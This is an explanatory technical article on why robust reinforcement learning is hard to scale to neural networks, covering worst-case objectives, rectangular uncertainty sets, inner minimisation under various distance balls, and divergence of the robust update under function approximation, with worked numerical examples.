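# Why robust reinforcement learning is hard to scale to neural networks: worst-case objectives, bi-level optimisation and adversaries

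## Reinforcement learning when the environment is uncertain

Robust reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the agent, to do well in the worst of a specified set of environments, not only in the one where it trains. This matters because engineers usually train agents in simulators, and a simulator never quite matches the robot, market or clinic it represents. Researchers have had exact methods for small problems since at least 2005, but extending them to agents built from neural networks has proved much harder.

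### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. The transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. For each state, it specifies either one action or a probability for each action. The standard theory assumes that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next, so a policy needs no memory of how the agent got there. These problems are called Markov decision processes.

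The agent aims for a high return, the sum of its rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value function V gives the return that the agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows its policy.

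Values of neighbouring states have to agree with one another. If the policy takes action a in state s, and the next state is s′, then

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

where r is the reward and E stands for the average over the next states, weighted by the transition model. This is the Bellman equation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it as a self-consistency condition, and the value function is the only function that satisfies it. For the best possible policy the equation changes in one place: the action a becomes whichever action makes the right-hand side largest.

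To solve the equation, we can start from any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the new guess, and repeat. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 fifty passes leave at most about half a per cent of the original error. An update that brings any two guesses closer together by at least a fixed factor is called a contraction, and repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting guess.

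The recipe requires a table with an entry for every state and a transition model written out as probabilities. In large problems the table is too big to store, since even a robot with ten sensors, each rounded to a hundred levels, has 10²⁰ states. The probabilities are also unavailable, because a simulator only gives samples of what happens after an action.

Neural networks deal with the table. A network is a function with many adjustable weights, and it can stand in for the table by taking a state as input and giving an estimated value as output. The general term for such a stand-in is a function approximator. Actor-critic methods train two of them. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function. In the simplest version that Murphy describes, one round of training goes like this:

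1. The actor reads the state s and draws an action at random from its current probabilities.
2. The simulator returns a reward r and a next state s′.
3. The algorithm computes the surprise, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the gap between what the critic predicted and what one real step plus the critic's own next prediction now suggest.
4. It adjusts the critic's weights to narrow the gap. It adjusts the actor's weights to make the chosen action more likely if δ was positive and less likely if δ was negative.

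Ordinary reinforcement learning can learn from samples alone, without using the transition probabilities. A single sampled next state gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average in the Bellman equation, and the noise cancels over many updates. This argument fails for robust reinforcement learning, which replaces the average with a worst case.

### From one environment to a set of them

The nominal model is the transition model of the simulator or environment in which the agent trains. It may be wrong for dull reasons. Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers typically estimate its probabilities from noisy data, and that the true probabilities may change while the policy is in use. The robust approach accepts this and replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, a collection of models against which the agent should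 be safe. The robust value of a policy is its expected return in the worst member of that set. Writing J(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under transition model P, and U for the uncertainty set, the objective is to find the policy π that achieves

max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ]

The policy is chosen first and held fixed while the minimum is taken over every model in the set. This search for the worst model is called the inner minimisation.

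*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark for these methods, traces the objective to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the name to Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya, who wanted a form of learning that accounted for both disturbances and modelling errors.

If the nominal model was estimated from data, statistical confidence intervals can supply the uncertainty set, as Tamar and colleagues note. Recent work more often uses a ball, which contains every model within a certain distance of the nominal one. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, taking the simulator's model as the nominal one. Most authors also assume rectangularity, which lets the worst case be chosen independently for each state and action.

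### What can be uncertain

Robust reinforcement learning classically targets uncertainty in the transition model, but disturbances can also enter elsewhere. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. Changes to the dynamics come from the gap between simulator and reality, from wind or friction, or from the machine itself. In one example, the length of a simulated robot's torso changes from 0.3 to 0.5.

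Even when the environment behaves as expected, a noisy or delayed sensor can give the agent a false reading of the state, which the agent then acts on. Here the uncertainty set contains possible readings instead of transition models. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which each component of the reading may differ from the truth by at most a fixed amount ε. The possible readings then fill a small box around the true state, and the worst case is the reading in that box that leads to the most harm over the rest of the run.

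The action carried out may also differ from the one the agent chose. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies two versions of this problem, one in which an adversary's action replaces the agent's with some fixed probability, and one in which an adversary adds a disturbance to the agent's action. The paper relates both to events that roboticists encounter, such as a sudden force on the robot.

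Finally, the rewards may be uncertain, because the designer may have misjudged what an outcome is worth or the pay-offs may drift. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) puts one uncertainty set around the nominal transition probabilities and another around the nominal rewards, each with its own budget for how far the true values may differ from the nominal ones. Gu and colleagues also distinguish a task whose true reward has changed from a task whose reward signal is corrupted when it reaches the agent. In the second case, the agent learns from incorrect rewards even though the task is unchanged.

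Chen and colleagues add delays in the control loop and changes in a scene's appearance to the list. They also warn that robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another. So a claim that a policy is robust is incomplete unless it specifies what the uncertainty set contains.

### A ledge and a detour

A small example shows what the robust objective changes. An agent has to cross a hillside by either a ledge or a detour. Crossing by the ledge gives a reward of 10, but slipping gives −100. The detour always gives 6. In the simulator, the agent slips on the ledge with probability 0.02, so the ledge has an expected reward of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, which is higher than the detour's.

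Suppose the designers do not trust the figure of 0.02 and think the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.05. In the worst case, 0.05, the ledge is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The detour is worth 6 whatever the probability, so it is the better choice by the worst-case criterion.

A third way to train is to draw the slip probability uniformly at random between 0 and 0.05 and maximise the average return. The average slip probability is then 0.025, which makes the ledge worth 7.25, so the ledge is again the better choice. This method is called domain randomisation, and *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) distinguishes it from robust reinforcement learning because it maximises the average return rather than the worst-case return. Both methods use the same range of environments, but the ledge's value falls linearly as the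 slip probability rises, so its average value depends only on the mean of the range and its worst-case value only on the top end. The two methods therefore make different choices whenever the break-even slip probability, about 0.036, lies between the mean and the top end.

| What the agent optimises | Slip probability that counts | Ledge | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in the nominal model | 0.02 | 7.8 | 6 | Ledge |
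| Worst case over 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 6 | Detour |
| Average over 0 to 0.05 | 0.025 (mean) | 7.25 | 6 | Ledge |

If the simulator is right, the robust agent gives up 1.8 on every crossing, but if the true slip probability is 0.05, it gains 1.5. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the designers think the top of their range is, which the robust objective doesn't take into account. Uncertainty about rewards can also change the choice. If the slip probability stays at 0.02 but the penalty for a slip can be as high as 300, the ledge's worst case drops to 3.8.

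The range from 0 to 0.05 is a ball of the kind described above. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two models' probabilities for the same event. With only two outcomes, it equals the difference between the slip probabilities. A total variation ball of radius 0.03 around 0.02 therefore runs from 0 to 0.05, stopping at 0 because probabilities can't be negative.

Other distances give different sets. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses four distances. Under two of them, Kullback–Leibler divergence and chi-square divergence, the set contains only models that reweight outcomes already possible under the nominal model. If the simulator gave a slip on the ledge zero probability, no ball of either kind, however large, would contain a model in which a slip could happen, but a total variation ball would.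 Huang and colleagues add that equal radii under different distances need not describe comparable disturbances, and that the designer's choice of radius does not guarantee that the true model lies inside the ball.

The example also shows why samples stop being enough. Suppose the critic's current estimate for the ledge is 7.8 and each crossing moves it one hundredth of the way towards the outcome. A safe crossing raises the estimate by 0.022, and a slip lowers it by 1.078. The simulator produces forty-nine safe crossings for every slip, on average, and forty-nine times 0.022 is exactly 1.078. The changes therefore cancel on average, and the estimate stays near the correct value for a slip probability of 0.02. Collecting more crossings makes that estimate more precise without moving it towards 4.5. We can work out 4.5 by hand because there are only two outcomes and a known range, but nobody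 could do the same for 10²⁰ states, where each state has its own worst case to find and its value depends on the worst cases further along the path.

### The claim in five premises

Eysenbach and Levine briefly give the usual explanation, which is that robust algorithms typically require solving an adversarial optimisation problem and have extra settings to tune. The full argument has five premises, and each has met objections.

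1. The robust objective contains an inner minimisation. This is true by definition. A trainer may still decide to optimise something easier that is guaranteed not to exceed the robust value, and Eysenbach and Levine prove that one widely used form of ordinary reinforcement learning does so, for a particular uncertainty set and with an altered reward.

2. When there are many states, an algorithm can neither compute that minimum exactly nor estimate it simply from samples. Tamar and colleagues put the reach of exact methods at small to medium-sized problems. Huang and colleagues find that swapping the true nominal model for a fitted one biases the worst case in a way that ordinary regression does not remove. Yet they also use formulas that, for Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets, turn the search over all possible models at a given state and action into a search for one number.

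3. Replacing the table of values with a function approximator can destroy convergence. Tamar and colleagues show that the robust update may diverge if a condition on the uncertainty set fails at even a single state. Where the condition holds, they prove that it converges, and for one family of approximators it converges regardless.

4. Practical methods must therefore solve a bi-level problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation, and they usually do it by training an adversary, a second network that chooses disturbances to lower the agent's return. "Must" is a strong word here. Of the fifteen robust methods that Chen and colleagues compare by structure, six train an adversarial network. The method of Andam and colleagues needs no extra network at all. Nor is nesting peculiar to robust training: Murphy notes that "bilevel optimization" is already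 a name for ordinary actor-critic methods in which the critic learns faster than the actor.

5. Solving the bi-level problem is costly and unstable. Andam and colleagues put the cost of training a second agent at roughly double the computation, and *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the back-and-forth between agent and adversary is often unstable in practice. The same paper replaces the trained adversary with a procedure that has convergence guarantees under suitable conditions. Many laboratories could afford a doubling, so if this premise is to explain why robust training scales badly, most of the weight falls on the instability.

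## The minimisation inside the robust Bellman equation

According to premise 2, an algorithm that faces many states can neither compute the worst case exactly nor estimate it simply from samples. Whether each claim holds depends on the uncertainty set and on what the algorithm knows about the nominal model. If the algorithm has a table of values and knows the nominal probabilities, it can find the worst case with little computation for most of the usual sets, as researchers have known for about twenty years.

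### One search for each state and action

Taken whole, the inner minimisation is a very large search. A problem with 500 states and 10 actions has 2.5 million transition probabilities, and the search ranges over all of them at once. The robust Bellman equation replaces it with 5,000 separate searches, each over the 500 probabilities that belong to one action in one state:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) ]

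Here P(s, a) is the set of distributions that the next state may follow after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Only the minimum is missing from the ordinary Bellman equation. Iyengar (2002) derived the robust equation in a technical report, *Robust dynamic programming*, which became one of the two founding papers of 2005. The other was *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005). Both papers are motivated by the concern that optimal policies can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities. Satia and Lave had already worked with a version of the equation in 1973, but Iyengar points out that they did not explicitly prove that its solution is the robust value.

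The algorithm is ordinary dynamic programming with an extra step. On each pass, it finds the worst distribution for every state and action before it picks the best action. The whole update is the robust Bellman operator.

### Rectangularity

The search can be split into separate problems only if the choice of distribution in one does not restrict the choices in the others. An uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular if any allowed distribution for one state-action pair can be combined with any allowed distributions for the other pairs. The weaker condition, s-rectangularity, requires this independence only between states, so the errors for two actions in the same state may still depend on each other.

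The worst case over two steps shows why dynamic programming needs this independence. The model determines both where the agent lands next and what each possible next state is worth. If the choices are independent, all the next states can take their worst values together, whatever distribution governs the first step, so the algorithm can compute those values once and treat them as fixed. If the choices are linked, the model that is worst for one state may rule out the model that is worst for another, and the equation then combines two models that cannot both be true. In *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) give the exact condition, which is that a single member of the set must solve every state's minimisation at the same time. They prove that, if rewards can take any form, only the two kinds of rectangular set meet this condition.

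Without such structure, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, credit the result to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). For example, suppose an unknown number x is the probability of success in one state and of failure in another, and the agent has to succeed in both. Its chance of doing so is x(1 − x), which is high in the middle of x's range and low at both ends, so a search that moves downhill reaches one end without checking the other. With fifty such numbers, tied together by further constraints, there may be 2⁵⁰ combinations of ends to compare.

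Under (s, a)-rectangularity some deterministic policy is always optimal, but under s-rectangularity the agent may have to randomise. Suppose the hillside has two ledges, each with a nominal slip probability of 0.02, and the designers believe that their errors in these two probabilities add up to at most 0.04. If the agent always takes the same ledge, in the worst case the whole error falls on that ledge, which raises its slip probability to 0.06 and lowers the expected reward to 3.4. If the agent chooses between the ledges by tossing a fair coin, it slips with probability at most 0.04 however the error is divided, and its expected reward is at least 5.6. An (s, a)-rectangular set can't represent the shared limit. It would have to allow a slip probability of 0.06 on both ledges at once, so randomising wouldn't improve the worst case.

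### What independence costs

Model errors in different states usually have common causes. A warehouse floor has roughly one coefficient of friction, yet a rectangular set contains models in which the floor is slippery in one aisle and grips in the next, so the minimisation can pick whichever lowers the robot's return more in each aisle.

Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green, in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and only later reveals its colour. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red is worth 1/3, because the proportion of blue to green doesn't affect the chance of drawing red. A rectangular set, however, allows a different worst-case proportion at each announcement. At the first, the worst case is that no ball is blue, which leaves a chance of 1/3 that the ball is not green. At the second,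 the worst case is that all 60 are blue, so a ball that is not green is red with probability 30/90. Multiplying the two gives 1/9, a third of the true value, even though no single urn can satisfy both worst cases.

Rectangularity also lets the model change between one visit to a state and the next, even if the real system never changes. This matters less, because Iyengar proves that a policy which depends only on the current state has the same worst-case value whether or not the model may change over time. Nilim and El Ghaoui add in a shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, that when the horizon is finite and rewards are discounted, the gap between the fixed-model and changing-model versions shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows. Neither result solves the urn problem, which comes from a link between different states.

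Researchers have tried to keep some links between transition probabilities by letting a few underlying factors drive them all. Grand-Clément and colleagues find that this gains little. Dynamic programming can solve the factor models they study only if the reward does not depend on the next state, and a policy's worst-case value is then the same as under the smallest rectangular set that contains the factor model. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that value iteration on a non-rectangular set gives the answer for the enclosing s-rectangular set. That answer is a valid bound on the robust value, but the resulting policy is too cautious and may do poorly on new data.

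How much return a robust policy gives up under the nominal model depends on the problem. Iyengar generated random stopping problems, in which the decision-maker chooses when to stop a process and collect a reward, and built the uncertainty sets from simulated data. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the robust policies earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary policies under the nominal model, but their worst-case return was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policies. Iyengar explains that the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states.

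### Why the update is a contraction

When values are stored in a table, repeating the robust update converges just as repeating the ordinary one does. If two tables of values, U and V, differ by at most d in any state, their averages under any one distribution also differ by at most d. If p* is the distribution in P(s, a) that gives V its lowest average, then the average of U under p* is at most d above that minimum. The minimum for U cannot exceed its average under p*, so it is also at most d above the minimum for V. Swapping the two tables gives the same bound in the other direction. Choosing the best action cannot widen the gap, for the same reason, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so each pass leaves a gap of at most γd.

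The contraction argument requires almost nothing of the uncertainty set, which need not be convex or small. Rectangularity is needed afterwards, to show that the values the update converges to are the robust values. The argument measures the gap between two value functions by their largest difference in any state, which causes problems once a function approximator replaces the table.

So robustness should not increase the number of passes, and it didn't in Iyengar's tests. On random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary value iteration took about 154 passes and robust value iteration about 152. Each robust pass took nearly twice as long. At 2,000 states, the robust version took 650 seconds and the ordinary version 136. That ratio of almost five is a steeper rise than the theory predicts. Iyengar called these results preliminary and the code unoptimised.

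### What each uncertainty set demands

The amount of computation in a pass depends on the shape of P(s, a). Suppose an action can lead to states worth 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that for now these are the only states. The nominal average is 5 + 2.4 + 0 = 7.4.

**Contamination.** Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use a set in which the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − R and an arbitrary distribution with probability R. The worst arbitrary distribution puts everything on the lowest-valued state, so the minimum is

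(1 − R) · (nominal average) + R · (lowest value of any state)

With R at 10 per cent, this gives 0.9 × 7.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.66. The algorithm no longer has to search over probabilities, but it needs the lowest value in the whole table, because "any state" includes states that this action never reaches under the nominal model. Adding one worth −50 as a fourth state would lower the result to 1.66.

**Total variation and norm balls.** A total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows a tenth of the probability to move. The worst case moves it from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, which leaves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and an average value of 6.4. In general, the algorithm sorts the states by value and moves probability from the highest-valued states to the lowest. Wang and Zou observe that this ball contains the 10 per cent contamination set, so its minimum must be the same or lower.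 They then mistakenly call the ball the less conservative of the two, when it is at least as conservative.

Total variation is half the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Balls can also be defined with other norms. If the radius is small enough that no probability would fall below zero, the minimum is the nominal average minus the radius times a measure of how spread out the values are. For an L1 ball, the measure is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. For an L2 ball, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, it is the square root of the summed squared distances of the values from their unweighted average. For an L∞ ball, which limits the largest single change, it is the sum of the values' distances from their median. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function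 Approximation*, object that each of these measures has to be computed from the entire value function. Using these formulas at larger radii also allows negative probabilities, which makes the policy more cautious than the true set requires.

**Kullback–Leibler and other f-divergence balls.** An f-divergence measures distance by the ratio of new to nominal probability for each outcome, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the best-known case. Write q for the nominal distribution and δ for the radius. The KL divergence of p from q is Σ p(s′) · log[p(s′)/q(s′)], and the minimum over all p within δ of q equals

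max over λ > 0 of [ −λ · log( Σ q(s′) · exp(−V(s′)/λ) ) − λδ ]

This is the dual form, which replaces the search over distributions with a search for a single number, λ. This number sets the penalty for departing from the nominal model. For a given λ, the worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V(s′)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so low-valued states gain probability and high-valued states lose it. A large λ leaves the nominal model almost unchanged. The right λ makes the divergence exactly δ.

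When δ = 0.02, this ball lies inside the total variation ball of radius 0.1 by a standard inequality, so the minimum is at least 6.4. The best λ is about 16.6. The sum inside the logarithm is then 0.652, its logarithm is −0.428, and the formula gives 7.09 − 0.33 = 6.76. The probabilities shift from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to roughly 0.42, 0.43 and 0.15.

When q is known, λ is easy to find because the function has a single peak, which the algorithm can locate by repeatedly halving an interval. But it has to find λ again for every state and action. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) characterises the worst KL model for a whole policy in the same way, using two constants for each state-action pair, neither of which has a closed form. General f-divergences also need two numbers per pair. Chi-square divergence is easier to handle. If no probability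 reaches zero, Iyengar's formula reduces to the nominal average minus the square root of the product of δ and the variance of the next-state values, which here gives 6.96 at a radius of 0.02.

| Set | Radius | Worst-case average | What the algorithm has to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 10% | 6.66 | Lowest value of any state |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 6.40 | States in order of value |
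| L2 norm | 0.1 | 6.69 | Plain average and spread over all states |
| L∞ norm | 0.1 | 6.40 | Median and distances from it |
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 6.76 | One number λ per state and action |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.02 | 6.96 | Mean and variance of next-state values |

Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move between states, so a model that sends the robot a centimetre off course is close to the nominal one even if the two never produce the same next state. The inner minimisation then searches for low-valued states near each likely next state. Zhou and colleagues accept that this approach can work in large state spaces, but the guarantees they know of cover only tabular planning.

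### With a table and a known model

These searches are manageable for small problems. Nilim and El Ghaoui solve the KL search in time roughly proportional to the number of states times a logarithm that depends on the required accuracy, and conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost".

A general-purpose solver can solve the minimisation over an L1 ball as a linear program, but its worst-case running time grows with about the fourth power of the number of states. Iyengar had already avoided this for (s, a)-rectangular sets by sorting the states, which takes time only slightly more than proportional to their number. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann later achieved similar growth for s-rectangular sets in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which also covers weighted L1 norms, where a change in probability counts for more at some states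 than at others. In a 2026 paper, they bring s-rectangular sets built from L1 norms, L2 norms and f-divergences into one framework. They report solution times several orders of magnitude shorter than those of commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor longer than those of ordinary dynamic programming.

Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, study (s, a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. They prove that an algorithm can evaluate a fixed policy exactly in polynomial time, and that it can find the best policy in polynomial time if the discount factor γ is fixed in advance. A theoretical gap remains when γ is part of the problem and may come arbitrarily close to 1. A polynomial algorithm for that case would also settle an old open question about parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs.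 This gap hardly explains why robust training is difficult with neural networks, because engineers normally fix γ and accept approximate answers.

### A ball around one sample

Every method so far assumes the nominal distribution q is known, but a simulator usually supplies only samples from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make each update from a single sample. The obvious robust version would build the uncertainty set around that sample and minimise over it.

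This fails completely with a KL ball. One draw, treated as a distribution, gives probability 1 to the sampled state and 0 to everything else. Every distribution in a KL ball gives zero probability to outcomes that have zero probability at its centre, so this ball contains only the sampled state, however large its radius. Its minimum is 10 with probability 0.5, 6 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.1. These average 7.4, so on average the algorithm learns the ordinary value instead of the correct robust value of 6.76, even though it does a worst-case calculation at every step.

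Two draws recover part of the pessimism. Averaging over all possible pairs, with the same radius of 0.02, gives about 7.09. The bias shrinks as the number of draws grows, but it is always upward. More training does not remove the bias if each update still uses one or two draws.

Total variation is also biased, but less so. A ball of radius 0.1 around a single draw lets a tenth of the probability move to the worst state, and the results average 0.9 × 7.4 = 6.66 instead of 6.4. Contamination also gives 6.66, but there it is the correct value. The contamination minimum is a fixed share of the nominal average plus a constant, so replacing the average with a one-draw estimate adds no bias. Wang and Zou use this to build a robust form of Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value for each state and action. They prove that it converges to the optimal robust values about as fast as ordinary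 Q-learning, within a constant factor. The norm formulas also stay unbiased with single draws, as long as the radius is small enough for them to hold.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters too. Nilim and El Ghaoui also use sets with the order reversed. A reversed ball around a single sampled state contains every distribution that gives that state a probability of at least e^(−δ). This is again a contamination set, so the minimisation again requires finding the lowest value of any state.

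### Which step fails with continuous states

A robot's joint angles and speeds can take any value in a range, so an algorithm cannot list every state in a table. Ordinary and robust learning can both handle this by updating a network at the states the agent visits. Robust learning must also compute a minimum over an uncertainty set, and the reason this fails depends on the set.

For contamination and norm balls, one sample per update is enough, but the algorithm also needs the minimum, median or spread of the value function over a continuous state space. Finding the minimum of a neural network's output is itself a hard optimisation problem. The lowest value among visited states is easy to find, but it can only equal or exceed the network's true minimum. The true minimum may also be unreliable, since it may well lie in a region the agent has never visited, where the network's output is an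 extrapolation.

The distributions in a KL ball only cover states that the nominal model can reach, so KL balls avoid this search. They instead require a λ for each of infinitely many state-action pairs, and a good λ depends on an average inside a logarithm, which can't be estimated from one draw. A simulator that engineers can reset to an exact state can provide many draws for the same pair, but a log of a real robot's movements will almost never contain the same continuous state twice.

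The second half of premise 2 is therefore too broad. Some worst cases can be estimated from ordinary samples without bias, but the usual uncertainty sets that allow this require a quantity taken over the whole state space. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the choice of set, and design new sets to fit what a simulator can provide.

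## When approximating the value function breaks convergence

Premise 3 is that replacing the table of values with a function approximator can prevent convergence. With a table, each robust update brings any two sets of values closer together, and the algorithm stores the result exactly. A function approximator usually can't store it exactly, because it has far fewer adjustable weights than there are states. After every update, the algorithm therefore has to replace the result with a function the approximator can represent, and this step can move the values apart again.

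### Fitting each update back

The theory is clearest for linear features. The designer describes each state s by a short list of numbers φ(s), its features, and the approximator estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·w. A problem with 10²⁰ states then needs only as many weights as there are features. The update gives a target value for each state, and the algorithm chooses the w that minimises

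Σ d(s) · [φ(s)·w − target(s)]²

where d(s) sets how much an error in state s counts. This least-squares fit is a projection. A robust update followed by the fit is the projected robust Bellman operator, which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2013.

In ordinary learning, the choice of d decides whether the repeated update and fit are sure to converge. Let d(s) be the share of time that the policy spends in state s in the long run, and measure the distance between two value functions by the square root of the d-weighted average of their squared differences. Three facts then give a contraction:

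1. Averaging over next states does not increase the distance. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and an agent whose state is distributed according to d is still distributed according to d one step later.
2. The fit does not increase the distance, because least squares with the same weights d cannot push two targets further apart.
3. Discounting multiplies the distance by γ.

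The first fact holds only if d matches the transition model that the update uses. If the data come from a different policy, the update may rely heavily on states that have little weight in the fit, and the guarantee no longer holds. This is why off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from another policy's data, can be unstable with function approximation.

Robust learning has the same mismatch even when the agent follows the policy it is evaluating. The data come from the nominal model, but the update uses the worst model in the set, under which the agent would visit states in different proportions. Roy, Xu and Pokutta (2017) conclude in *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* that every robust method is off-policy.

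### A two-state example

Suppose a robot can be in one of two states, A or B, and every reward is zero, so the correct value of both states is zero under any model. The approximator has a single weight w and gives A the value w and B the value 2w, so it can represent the correct values exactly with w = 0. In the nominal model, the robot's next state is B with probability 0.1 whatever its current state, so it spends a tenth of its time in B. The discount factor is 0.99.

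When w = −1, A is worth −1 and B is worth −2. The ordinary update averages the next state's value, 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1, and discounts it to about −1.09, which is the target for both states. No single w gives A and B the same non-zero value, so the algorithm uses the best fit, which is w ≈ −0.92 with weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. Each pass shrinks the error by about 8 per cent.

If the probability of moving to B can now lie anywhere between 0 and 0.3, the worst case is 0.3, because B currently has the lower value. The average falls to −1.3, the discounted target is about −1.29, and the best fit is w ≈ −1.09. The error grows by 9 per cent on this pass and on every later one. After fifty passes, w is about −71.

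The mismatch in the weights causes the divergence. If the fit gave B a weight of 0.3, matching the time the robot would spend there in the worst case, the first pass would give w ≈ −0.88 and the error would shrink. But the algorithm can't simply adopt those weights, because the worst case depends on the current values. If w had started at +1, B would have had the higher value, the worst case would have been a probability of 0, and the original weights would have worked.

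### How far the worst case may depart

Tamar and colleagues found a condition that rules out such divergence. Write P̂ for the exploration model, the transition probabilities under which the agent collects its data, and let d be the long-run visiting shares under P̂. The condition is that some β below 1 satisfies

γ · P(s′ | s, π(s)) ≤ β · P̂(s′ | s, π(s))

for every model P in the uncertainty set, every state s and every next state s′. The projected robust operator is then a contraction that shrinks distances by a factor of β.

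The proof starts as it did for tables. At any state, the robust updates of two value functions, y and z, differ by at most γ times the average of |y − z| under the model P that is worst for one of them. By the condition, this is at most β times the average of |y − z| under P̂. This bound involves only P̂, which matches d, so averaging under P̂ doesn't increase the d-weighted distance. The fit doesn't increase it either.

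The condition is severe. Since β is below 1, no transition may become more than 1/γ times as likely as under the exploration model.

| Discount factor | Largest increase in any transition | 0.5 may rise to just under | 0.02 may rise to just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.556 | 0.0222 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 0.526 | 0.0211 |
| 0.98 | 2.0% | 0.510 | 0.0204 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.505 | 0.0202 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.5005 | 0.0200 |

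Any probability that one transition gains must come from others, so at a discount factor γ of 0.99 the uncertainty set fits inside a total variation ball of radius about 0.01. A transition with zero probability under the exploration model must have zero probability in every model in the set. The slip probability in the ledge example could rise from 0.02 to 0.05 only if γ were below 0.4.

Even within these limits, the iteration may converge to a poor value function. Its error is at most 1/(1 − β) times the error of the best possible fit. With a discount of 0.99 and no terminal states, β is at least 0.99, so this factor is at least 100. It rises to about 200 if the uncertainty set lets transitions become half a per cent more likely.

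Transitions to a terminal state, which ends the run, are exempt from the condition. This helps in optimal stopping problems, because if the condition holds for data from a policy that never stops, it holds for every other policy too. Storing a state's exact value does not exempt that state from the condition. Tamar and colleagues give a counterexample in which the condition fails at one state, whose value is stored exactly, and the iteration can still diverge.

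The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the two-state example, it allows the probability of moving to B to rise from 0.1 to just under 0.101, but the iteration converges up to about 0.19. Tamar, Mannor and Xu (2014), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs using Function Approximation*, tested the method on option trading with γ = 0.98 and an uncertainty set so large that the condition was "severely violated". They had no trouble with convergence in any experiment and concluded that the condition is not a serious limitation in practice. But option trading is a fairly forgiving test, because every option expires by a fixed date, the price can only move up or down by a set factor at each step, and the trader only decides when to stop.

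They also bound the loss from choosing policies with approximate values. If every evaluation is within ε of the robust value in every state, the resulting policies end up within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the optimum. At a discount of 0.99 that is 19,800 times ε, but robustness does not cause this, since ordinary policy iteration has the same factor. The contraction result does not guarantee the small error in every state that this bound assumes, because it only controls an average over the states the agent visits.

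### Approximators that average

The condition is unnecessary for some approximators. An averager sets each state's value to a weighted average of the targets, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Examples include a grid with one value per cell, kernel smoothing, and averaging over the nearest stored states. If two sets of targets differ by at most some amount in every state, so do their averages. The robust update shrinks the largest difference between two value functions, and the fit never increases it, so the combination converges for any rectangular uncertainty set and any discount factor below 1.

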